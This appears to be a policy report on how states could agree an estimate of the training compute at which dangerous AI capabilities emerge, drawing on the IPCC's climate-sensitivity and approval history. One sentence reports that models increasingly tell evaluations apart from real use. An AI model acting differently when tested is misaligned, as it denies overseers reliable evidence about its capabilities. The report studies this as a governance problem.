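# Producing an internationally agreed estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin

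## What the estimate would state and why it is not the cap

Artificial intelligence (AI) models acquire their abilities through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers as it processes large amounts of data. Developers have made models more capable in large part by using more computing power for training. Some researchers expect that models past a certain size will be able to do serious harm, and several groups have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a single model. Such a limit raises the unsettled questions of how much training compute makes a model dangerous and whether states could agree on the answer. A rough precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body through which governments commission and approve assessments of climate science.

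Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^25. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand chips about a year.

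A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe, large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Danger-onset compute is the amount of training compute at which a model first acquires a specified dangerous capability. The capability has to be specified because each one may begin at a different amount of compute. A compute cap is an agreed rule that limits the training compute of any one model, whereas danger-onset compute is an unknown fact about the technology.

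### How large existing models are

Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so most available figures are outside estimates. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only a few models with estimates above 10^25 FLOP, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it places near the state of the art as of August 2025, and counts between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) says the largest runs had probably passed 10^26.

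Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single data center could by then repeat the GPT-4 training run more than 20 times a month.

When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. That is a sensible way to fill a database, but a panel that used these estimates to fit capability against compute would partly be fitting capability against figures derived from test scores, which are themselves a measure of capability.

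### Why the unknown needs a probability distribution

Researchers have found scaling laws that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting data, and Heim and Koessler observe that lower error tends to go with greater ability. The link is loose, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear. They note that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

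Developers normally cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even in a model they already have. A model's performance depends on the examples and prompts that testers choose, which makes it hard to prove that a model cannot do something. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

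The estimate also has to state whether it counts only the main training run, called pre-training, or also the refinement that follows. Otherwise, two readers will attach different models to the same number. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinement techniques can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, or 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. They would count pre-training alone, partly because refinement used little compute when they wrote. Others would include refinement, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records the disagreement as unresolved.

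The estimate also needs a date, because the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin falls as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found algorithmic efficiency improving by a factor of two to six each year, so developers need that much less compute to reach the same performance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concludes that a model below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that a capability only the largest investors can produce at first soon comes within reach of many more actors. A panel could partly avoid this problem by stating its estimate in "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency, but Heim and Koessler consider that much harder to measure than plain compute.

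Too much is uncertain for experts to justify a single figure, but they can give a probability distribution that states, for each amount of compute, how likely they think it is that danger has begun by that point. These probabilities are degrees of belief about one unknown quantity, because there is no long series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Most of the uncertainties multiply, such as a twofold gain in efficiency and a fivefold improvement from refinement, so the distribution is best expressed in orders of magnitude.

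### One estimate, two caps

The following numbers are illustrative, and no panel has issued them. Suppose that experts judge danger-onset compute for some capability to be lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 10^27 FLOP, so they think it as likely as not that danger begins below that point, and the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude. A state then chooses its tolerated risk, the probability of crossing the danger point that it is willing to accept, and finds the amount of compute at which the distribution reaches that probability:

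log10(cap) = 27 + 1.5 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the tolerated probability lies, which is −1.28 for 10% and −2.33 for 1%. A state that tolerates a 10% chance subtracts 1.92 from 27 and caps at about 10^25.1 FLOP. A state that tolerates 1% subtracts 3.49 and caps at about 10^23.5. The first cap is about 37 times the second, although the two governments agree on the science.

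The higher cap allows as much compute as about 1,200 A100 chips running at full speed for a year, and the lower cap allows as much as about 33. The lower cap is about a ninth of the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3, so the more cautious government would be asking the world to stop making models of a size that dozens of developers had already made.

That factor of 37 depends on the spread of the distribution, not its median. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the same two tolerances give caps that differ by a factor of 11, and with half an order of magnitude, by a factor of about three. Research that narrows the distribution would bring governments' caps closer together even if no government changed its risk tolerance.

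Evidence on existing models might affect the caps even more, because both depend on the lower tail, the small probability that danger begins at much less compute than the central estimate. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that if a model demonstrably lacks a capability, models that should perform worse lack it too. If testers could clear every model up to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the panel would remove that part of the distribution, about 42% of it, and rescale the rest. The caps would move to roughly 8.3 × 10^26 and 5.3 × 10^26, less than a factor of two apart. Testers cannot currently do this, and a run that was harmless with 2025 methods may not be harmless with later ones.

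A fixed cap, however, becomes riskier over time. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of two to six each year, the range Bengio and colleagues cite, and the spread stays the same, the government that accepted a 10% risk would face a risk of between 19% and 40% two years later under the same cap.

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the risk that a proposed cap would tolerate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of treaty proposals, finds that the four proposals that name a figure set strict caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. On the illustrative distribution, 10^24 corresponds to a risk of about 2% and 10^27 to one of 50%. Without a separate estimate, nobody can tell whether the proposals disagree about where danger begins or about how much risk to accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its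 cap at 10^24 because its drafters expect danger to begin at a higher level and want a buffer against algorithmic progress. Both reasons are respectable, but a government that objected to the figure would not know whether it disagreed with the estimate of danger or with the buffer.

Tolerated risk here refers only to the chance of crossing the danger point, which is not the same as the chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of catastrophe. He argues that whether a capability does harm depends on safeguards, testing and developers' willingness to hold a model back. He is right about catastrophe. A state with strong safeguards could reasonably tolerate a higher chance of crossing, which is one more reason that tolerances differ and that scientists cannot choose one for a state.

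### Three meanings of "agreed"

An estimate can be "agreed" because experts endorse the text or because governments approve it. The *International AI Safety Report* is close to the first model. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Governments do approve the IPCC's summaries, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Approving a finding makes it harder for governments to disown it later, but the approval process also lets them alter it to suit themselves first.

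A treaty may instead adopt the number. Its parties then owe it to one another to comply, even if they do not believe that danger begins there. Negotiators can settle on 10^25 because it is round, or because existing law already uses it to trigger scrutiny. One kind of agreement does not guarantee the others. Experts may endorse a range that governments refuse to approve, and governments may sign a cap while holding quite different views of where danger begins.

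### Whether negotiators need the estimate

An agreed estimate would narrow the dispute over the cap. Once delegations agreed on the distribution, they could translate each proposed cap into a risk and argue about that risk openly. The estimate would also give them a reason to revise the cap without conceding to anyone. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* asks for an IPCC-style body to establish shared facts, but doubts that a decade-long consensus process can keep up with a technology that shifts every few months. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* similarly argues that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. No shared definition of an AI incident exists for the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. An agreed estimate would also give a state that wants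 a high cap a motive to push for a higher estimate.

The contrary view is that states could bargain over a cap, or something with the same effect, without an agreed estimate. The bargain proposed in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) does not depend on where danger begins. Salib argues that the obstacle is that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

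Others would replace compute as the unit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects better techniques to make any fixed compute threshold outdated and suggests broad capability tests, without trying to pinpoint where danger emerges. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps but gives no values for them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI favours thresholds in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Whatever the unit, somebody still has to judge which score is dangerous and how much risk to accept. OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Compute still has one advantage for a treaty, because an inspector can estimate it before a training run begins.

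A freeze at the present frontier comes closest to doing without the estimate. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group, proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models while allowing chips that only run approved ones. The frontier is a visible place to stop, and states could accept it for reasons unrelated to the estimate. But a freeze there assumes either that danger begins above the frontier or that the risk already incurred is acceptable, and the article concedes that the freeze's duration depends on how fast training efficiency improves. As efficiency rises, the remaining chips can train more capable models, so the parties would need some estimate of the compute at which danger begins to know how long the freeze would still protect them.

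## How the IPCC came to agree a likely range for climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have spent more than forty years estimating equilibrium climate sensitivity, a quantity that resembles danger-onset compute. Climate sensitivity is the amount by which the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubled. Nobody can measure it directly, yet any government that wants to limit warming needs some estimate of it. The worst consequences lie in the upper tail of its distribution, because a more sensitive climate warms more for the same emissions, whereas for danger-onset compute they lie in the lower tail.

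A limit on CO2 depends on that tail much as a compute cap does. If CO2 were the only influence on temperature, long-run warming would equal the sensitivity multiplied by the number of times CO2 has doubled from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million. A government that wants to keep warming to 2°C and plans on a sensitivity of 3°C can accept about 445 parts per million. If it wants to meet that goal even at a sensitivity of 5°C, it must stop at about 370, which the atmosphere passed around the year 2000.

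Climate sensitivity is easier to estimate than danger-onset compute. It barely changes within a human lifetime, so scientists assessing it in 2021 were refining the same number that others estimated in 1979, whereas better algorithms lower danger-onset compute every year. The uncertainty about sensitivity is also far smaller. The top of the IPCC's likely range has never been more than three times the bottom, while in the illustrative distribution for danger-onset compute given earlier, the top of the equivalent range is about 700 times the bottom.

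### The rules for attaching a probability

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess what other scientists have published, and because hundreds of people write each assessment, they need a common vocabulary for doubt. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the version that authors used for the Fifth Assessment and again for the Sixth. It has two measures. Likelihood is a probability, and authors may express it in words from a fixed scale:

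| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is likely as well as very likely. A "likely range" for sensitivity can leave up to 34% of the probability outside it, and the term doesn't specify how much lies above the range and how much below. Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer authors to give a full probability distribution or a numerical range when they know enough to do so.

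Confidence, the other measure, is a judgement of how well founded a finding is, and the note says it should not be read as a probability. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both grades, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. No formula converts the two grades into a confidence level, so two teams could look at the same evidence and agreement and assign different levels. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two grades and assign no confidence level.

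What authors may attach to a number depends on how much they know about it:

| What authors can establish | What they may attach |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | The grades for evidence and agreement |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood where possible, otherwise confidence |
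| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Under these rules, authors don't assign a probability to a quantity known only to the nearest factor of ten, which would be awkward for a panel on compute. They may, however, derive a probability from a formal survey of experts as well as from observations or models, so the lack of a long record of past cases doesn't in itself rule one out.

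Mastrandrea and colleagues also anticipated some of the ways groups of experts go wrong. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they anchor on earlier values more than the evidence justifies. The note suggests that each author write down a private estimate before discussion starts. It warns against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, it asks authors to describe the tails of a distribution, with numbers where they can.

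### Forty years of one range

The American meteorologist Jule Charney led the study group that produced the first influential estimate, for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979. The group put the sensitivity near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. It drew on simulations from two teams of climate modellers and used its own judgement to allow for possible errors in the models. The IPCC's first three assessments, published between 1990 and 2001, kept Charney's range of 1.5–4.5°C.

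| Assessment | Range | What else the authors stated |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report (1979) | 1.5–4.5°C | Most probable value near 3°C |
| IPCC First to Third (1990–2001) | 1.5–4.5°C | |
| IPCC Fourth (2007) | Likely 2–4.5°C | Best estimate about 3°C; below 1.5°C very unlikely |
| IPCC Fifth (2013) | Likely 1.5–4.5°C | No best estimate; below 1°C extremely unlikely, above 6°C very unlikely |
| IPCC Sixth (2021) | Likely 2.5–4°C | Best estimate 3°C; very likely 2–5°C |

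The meaning of the range 1.5 to 4.5 °C changed over time. It was first given as a probable error, which in statistics strictly marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value. The Fifth Assessment, 34 years later, gave the same range a probability of at least 66%. Anyone comparing only the numbers would have missed what scientists had learned in between.

The range also widened once, when the Fifth Assessment returned the lower end to 1.5°C after the Fourth had raised it to 2°C. This was partly because several new studies had inferred a low sensitivity from the warming measured since the nineteenth century. Those studies disagreed with other kinds of evidence, and the Fifth Assessment gave no best estimate. By the Sixth Assessment, climate scientists had concluded that the uneven warming of the oceans made the historical record a poor guide to high values, and the lower end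 rose to 2.5°C. A treaty limit that followed the agreed estimate automatically would have reversed direction twice within fourteen years.

### How independent evidence narrowed it

The upper tail is hard to remove because of the physics. To a good approximation,

S = F / λ

where S is the sensitivity, F is the extra heat that a doubling of CO2 traps, and λ is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. Take F as 4 watts per square metre and λ as 1.3, which gives a sensitivity of 3.1°C. If λ is really 1.7, the sensitivity falls to 2.4°C. If λ is 0.9, an error of the same size in the other direction, it rises to 4.4°C. Scientists who are equally unsure in both directions about λ, which depends largely on how clouds respond to warming, therefore end up with a long tail of high sensitivities.

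Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, addressed that tail by combining three lines of evidence: scientists' understanding of individual processes such as cloud changes, the record of warming since the nineteenth century, and traces of much older climates. Each line has different weaknesses. Sherwood and colleagues stress that none is conclusive by itself, that most scientists fully understand only one or a few of them, and that interpreting each one requires assumptions that nobody can prove.

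They combined the evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies together how probable each piece of evidence would be if the sensitivity had a given value:

p(S given E1, E2, E3) ∝ p(S) × p(E1 given S) × p(E2 given S) × p(E3 given S)

The first term on the right, the prior, is the probability one assigns to S before seeing the evidence. Suppose each of three lines of evidence is three times as probable if the sensitivity is 3°C as if it is 6°C. Each is weak alone, but together they favour 3°C by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3). This multiplication is valid only if the lines are independent. If the same hidden error affected all three, the odds might be little better than 3 to 1.

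A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The best evidence against very high values came from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. CO2 was much lower then, so an extremely sensitive climate should have made the world colder than the traces show. Sherwood and colleagues judged this strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Their main calculation put 66% of the probability between 2.6 and 3.9°C. When they changed the prior and other assumptions that were hard to quantify, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

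The Sixth Assessment reached nearly the same result by a similar method. It also stopped counting the sensitivities of climate models as a separate line of evidence, which was sensible given that some of the newest models had sensitivities above 5°C. The likely range narrowed from 3°C wide to 1.5°C in eight years. The change at the high end matters more to a cautious government, because the Fifth Assessment had allowed up to a 10% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C, while the Sixth put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at roughly 5%.

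An AI panel probably could not repeat this soon. Climate scientists had evidence from ice ages and thermometer records that depended little on their models. Most evidence about the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin comes from tests on the same few families of AI models, and a flaw in the tests could affect all of it.

### What the sea-level range left out

The Fourth Assessment showed that an agreed range can mislead even when every statement about it is defensible. Its Summary for Policymakers projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets, but excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres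 over centuries to millennia, and satellite observations had recently shown parts of it changing much faster than in the models.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) used interviews and documents to reconstruct the options open to the IPCC authors. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with warnings attached, set out several rough estimates side by side, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. Instead they calculated what they could calculate well and assumed that the recent flow of ice would continue more or less unchanged. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes the loss of an Antarctic estimate partly to new observations and partly to how the IPCC had chosen its writing groups and how those groups worked together.

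Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that this was a general hazard of seeking agreement. The IPCC had emphasised expected outcomes, which then became fixed in policymakers' minds, but governments also needed to know about extreme possibilities that consensus might leave out. In extracts printed in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they note that the uncertainty about sea level appeared smaller in the 2007 assessment than in the previous one, with a lower upper bound, just as observations were showing that the models lacked something important. They add that assessments of the ozone layer played down chemical reactions missing from the models until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

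Solomon, Alley and colleagues (2008) defended the assessment in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, accusing Oppenheimer's group of making misleading statements and pointing to the warnings in the summary's text. The summary did state that understanding of rapid ice flow was limited and that there was "no consensus" on its size, in a passage that RealClimate (2007) quoted at the time. The heading of the sea-level table also mentioned the exclusion. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers notice numbers and often ignore the qualifications, and that people were citing the 59 centimetres without any. In Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer gives the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was no great problem.

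Oppenheimer's group had the stronger argument. The dispute was about what readers would take away, and people had quoted the figure without the warning in the table heading. The 2010 guidance does not remove the problem, because it tells scientists to use numbers for what they understand well and words for what they understand badly. Where the badly understood part is also the most dangerous, a reader who skips the words will underestimate the risk.

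The Sixth Assessment partly fixed this problem. For a scenario with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, using only processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence. It stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, and the main sea-level chart showed this higher path as a dashed line above the likely ranges. The report gave the higher path no probability. A coastal planner can still use it to test a sea wall, but a government that tolerates a 1% risk can't tell whether 2 metres lies inside or outside its tolerance. Negotiators who derived a compute cap from a risk tolerance would have the same difficulty with a low-confidence warning about danger at small amounts of compute.

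### How readers take the words

Even a well-chosen word may not convey the intended probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the IPCC's authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's translation table at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence, one using the official ranges and the other narrower ones.

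Very few people understood the terms as the IPCC defined them, as the share whose whole range fell within the official one shows:

| Term | Sentences only | With translation table |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them thought "very likely", which means at least 90%, meant less than 70%. "Very unlikely" means at most 10%, but among readers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33%, no lower than the median for "unlikely". The readers' age, sex and opinions about climate change did not explain the spread. Printing the numbers next to the words helped more than the table did. It reduced the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and the share of best estimates outside the official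 ranges from 53% to 41%.

The results for the negative terms probably exaggerate the problem. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote four sentences, replacing "likely" or "very likely" with its opposite. Three of the six negative sentences ended up with a double negative, such as that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which may have confused some readers. But the same shift towards the middle appeared for "very likely", where the sentences were straightforward.

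A 2012 repeat with a nationally representative sample of Americans gave the same result, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). In 2014 Budescu's team published a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses, which Budescu (2016) summarises for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample the public read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning and made them more alike across languages, which is useful for a text that delegations will read in translation.

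Budescu would go further and change the scale itself. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed ways to build such scales from how people use the words. When Budescu's team derived cut-off points from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones, about 40% of the British and Australian answers were consistent with the new scale and 26% with the IPCC's. He also wants categories that don't overlap, and wants authors to be free to print a narrower range beside a word when the evidence supports one. The drawback is that a new scale would break with decades of earlier findings, in which "likely" has meant at least 66%.

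These were members of the public. A diplomat with scientific advisers would presumably do better, but ministers, legislators and journalists might not. Their errors would also run in opposite directions on the two sides of a negotiation. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% underrates a firm finding, while one who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% greatly overrates a remote danger. The second mistake matters more for a cap that depends on the lower tail.

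### Whether IPCC authors err toward caution

Although critics have often accused climate scientists of alarmism, Brysse and colleagues claim that scientists err "on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and detachment, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Outside pressure also encourages caution. In 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but the winter turned out warmer than expected, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, an ozone scientist whom Brysse and colleagues interviewed, suggested that the IPCC's authors privately expected worse outcomes than they published.

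Critics who think the IPCC is too cautious get their best evidence from comparing its projections with what happened. The Third Assessment projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the models used in the Fourth Assessment had simulated. Researchers who studied how scientists conduct assessments found no evidence of fraud or deliberate distortion and little reason to doubt the results overall, but they did find a tendency to underestimate the severity of threats (Common Dreams, 2019). Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the certainty terms in the Fifth Assessment and found their tone "remarkably conservative". This is weaker support, because the evidence may justify cautious wording.

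Brysse and colleagues fairly report exceptions to this pattern of underestimation. The First Assessment projected more warming and more sea-level rise than followed, and later temperature projections were broadly right. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a separate expert group. The comparisons that point to underestimation overlap heavily, and several rest on the same sea-level record over less than two decades. Oppenheimer also helped to write several of the critical papers, so they are not independent. Scientists who worked on the Fourth Assessment, including Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, told the interviewers that leaving out rapid ice loss was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

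Climate sensitivity fits the theory badly. Brysse and colleagues suggest that the early figure of 3°C became an anchor that only strong evidence could shift. They mention a 2005 experiment in which thousands of runs of simplified climate models gave a nearly 5% probability that sensitivity is above 8°C, a result that the Fourth Assessment did little to pursue. The IPCC may have been anchored in 2007, but evidence since then, from the ice age and elsewhere, has made values that high look very improbable, and the best estimate is still 3°C.

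A more recent challenge comes from Galiani and colleagues, who used three large language models to score texts and found that the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers lean towards more extreme conclusions than the technical summaries beneath them. The result held for all three models, although they may share biases about what sounds extreme. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* presents the study as the first evidence that the IPCC's process amplifies the science. The finding doesn't contradict Brysse and colleagues, who compared projections with outcomes, because a summary can be more dramatic than the chapters it condenses while both understate what later happens.

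Both effects would influence an estimate of danger-onset compute. Reticent scientists would tend to place the start of danger at a higher level of compute, which would raise every cap derived from their estimate. A summary that stated the findings more strongly than the scientists had would lower the caps, but the IPCC's experience gives no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

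## How governments contested the IPCC's account of dangerous warming

The IPCC could narrow its range for climate sensitivity without deciding how much warming is too much. Governments had already promised to answer that question when they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. This should happen soon enough that ecosystems can adapt naturally, food production stays secure and economic development can continue sustainably. The article doesn't specify a concentration or temperature, and its conditions can conflict, since very fast cuts would help ecosystems but might slow development.

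### Why the IPCC would not name a danger point

In the IPCC's Third Assessment, *Climate Change 2001* (2001), governments approved a summary stating that science supplies essential evidence for determining what is dangerous, but that the decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Part of the reason is that harm and people's capacity to adapt vary by region. Warming that an inland northern country could absorb may leave an atoll uninhabitable, and no measurement can settle how much weight that loss deserves. The longer text behind the summary separated risk assessment, which experts can do, from risk management, which it left to decision makers.

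A panel on AI would face a smaller version of this problem. Experts can estimate how much compute it would take for a model to first be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because somebody has specified that capability. But choosing which capabilities to specify is the kind of value judgement the IPCC declined to make.

### The burning embers

The Third Assessment listed five "reasons for concern" rather than a danger point. They were damage to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs and small island states, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage across the world, and large-scale discontinuities such as the loss of an ice sheet. A diagram called the "burning embers" has a column for each reason, which changes from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises and the risk grows.

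Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, interviewed 11 scientists who had worked on the diagram. The literature on climate impacts was sparse, so the IPCC authors had to use personal judgement to decide where each colour should change. They based the diagram on a "traffic light" that other researchers had published in 1990 and 1991, which turned from green to amber at 1°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2°C. They also considered a green-to-red scheme but rejected it because green suggested that some warming was safe.

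The authors did not rank the five columns or combine them into one. *Assessing dangerous climate change* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) explains that no single measure could capture such different harms. It lists seven criteria for calling a vulnerability "key", including the size, timing and reversibility of the damage. IPCC authors applied six and left out the importance of the system at risk, which they considered a matter for decision makers.

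The table shows roughly how much warming above the 1990 level turns each column of the diagram red, meaning that risks become substantial or severe. The first two columns of figures come from Smith and colleagues' 2009 update of the diagram, and the last comes from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment. Warming since pre-industrial times is about 0.6°C higher than these figures.

| Reason for concern | 2001 | 2009 | 2014 |
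|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1–2°C | From just above 0°C; severe from about 1°C | About 1°C |
| Extreme weather | 1–2°C | Just below 1°C | About 1°C |
| Distribution of harm | 2–3°C | 1–2°C | Above 2°C |
| Total damage | 2–3°C | No higher than just above 2°C | About 3°C |
| Large-scale discontinuities | Above 4–5°C | About 2.5°C | Above 3°C |

Every column turned red at a lower temperature in 2009 than in 2001. Smith and colleagues gave several reasons, including damage already observed, such as deaths in the 2003 European heat wave, and new evidence about the ice sheets. Some thresholds moved back up in 2014. The Fifth Assessment defined its colours differently and measured warming from the 1986–2005 average, so the last two columns of the table are only roughly comparable. Even so, expert judgement about the same harms moved by half a degree or more within a few years.

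The Fourth Assessment of 2007 omitted the embers diagram. Its writers had been reluctant to reuse the 2001 framework wholesale, and they did not decide to update the diagram until late in the writing. They presented the new version at the session where governments approved the summary, but the underlying chapter did not contain it, which gave delegations a procedural objection. Stephen Schneider, who led the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels "accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was "too much of a judgment". Grist relayed a report by the journalist Andrew Revkin that the main opposition came from officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme also blame the tight schedule and objections from the working group's own leaders.

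The objecting governments were right that the colours rested on judgement and that red suggests danger, but the wording they accepted rested on the same judgement. According to Smith and colleagues, governments approved the updated findings in the 2007 summaries, so the dispute removed the diagram but left the findings in the text. Smith and colleagues published the new embers diagram two years later in a scientific journal, without government approval. The Fifth Assessment included the diagram in the chapter itself, and governments approved it for the summary. They have also approved later versions.

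Michael Mastrandrea and Schneider had meanwhile used the embers to estimate the probability of dangerous climate change. In 2004 they marked the temperature at which each of the 2001 columns turned red and treated the five points as a cumulative distribution for the danger threshold. Mahony and Hulme report that the pair found stronger climate policy could reduce the chance of crossing the threshold from around 45% to near zero. A panel estimating danger-onset compute would do something similar, but it should avoid a flaw in this method. The five points describe different harms, so they are not five estimates of one unknown. Much of the spread reflects how much a person minds losing coral reefs as opposed to ice sheets, and more research would not remove that part. A panel that pooled its estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons into one curve would make the same mistake.

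### Line-by-line approval

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments accept the full report, often more than a thousand pages long, as a balanced treatment of its subject without discussing each line. They approve the Summary for Policymakers, about 30 pages long, sentence by sentence.

The scientists who co-chair the working group are responsible for drafting the summary. Experts and governments review it, and governments then send final written comments. Governments approve the summary at a meeting of about five days, which *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes from interviews and earlier studies. Delegations sometimes receive the final draft only a day or an hour before the meeting opens. The chair projects the text on a screen with the current passage in yellow, and any member government may object to it. In 1990, lobbyists for the fossil fuel industry and environmental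 groups could also suggest wording, but during the approval of the next assessment a co-chair asked them to leave the speaking to governments.

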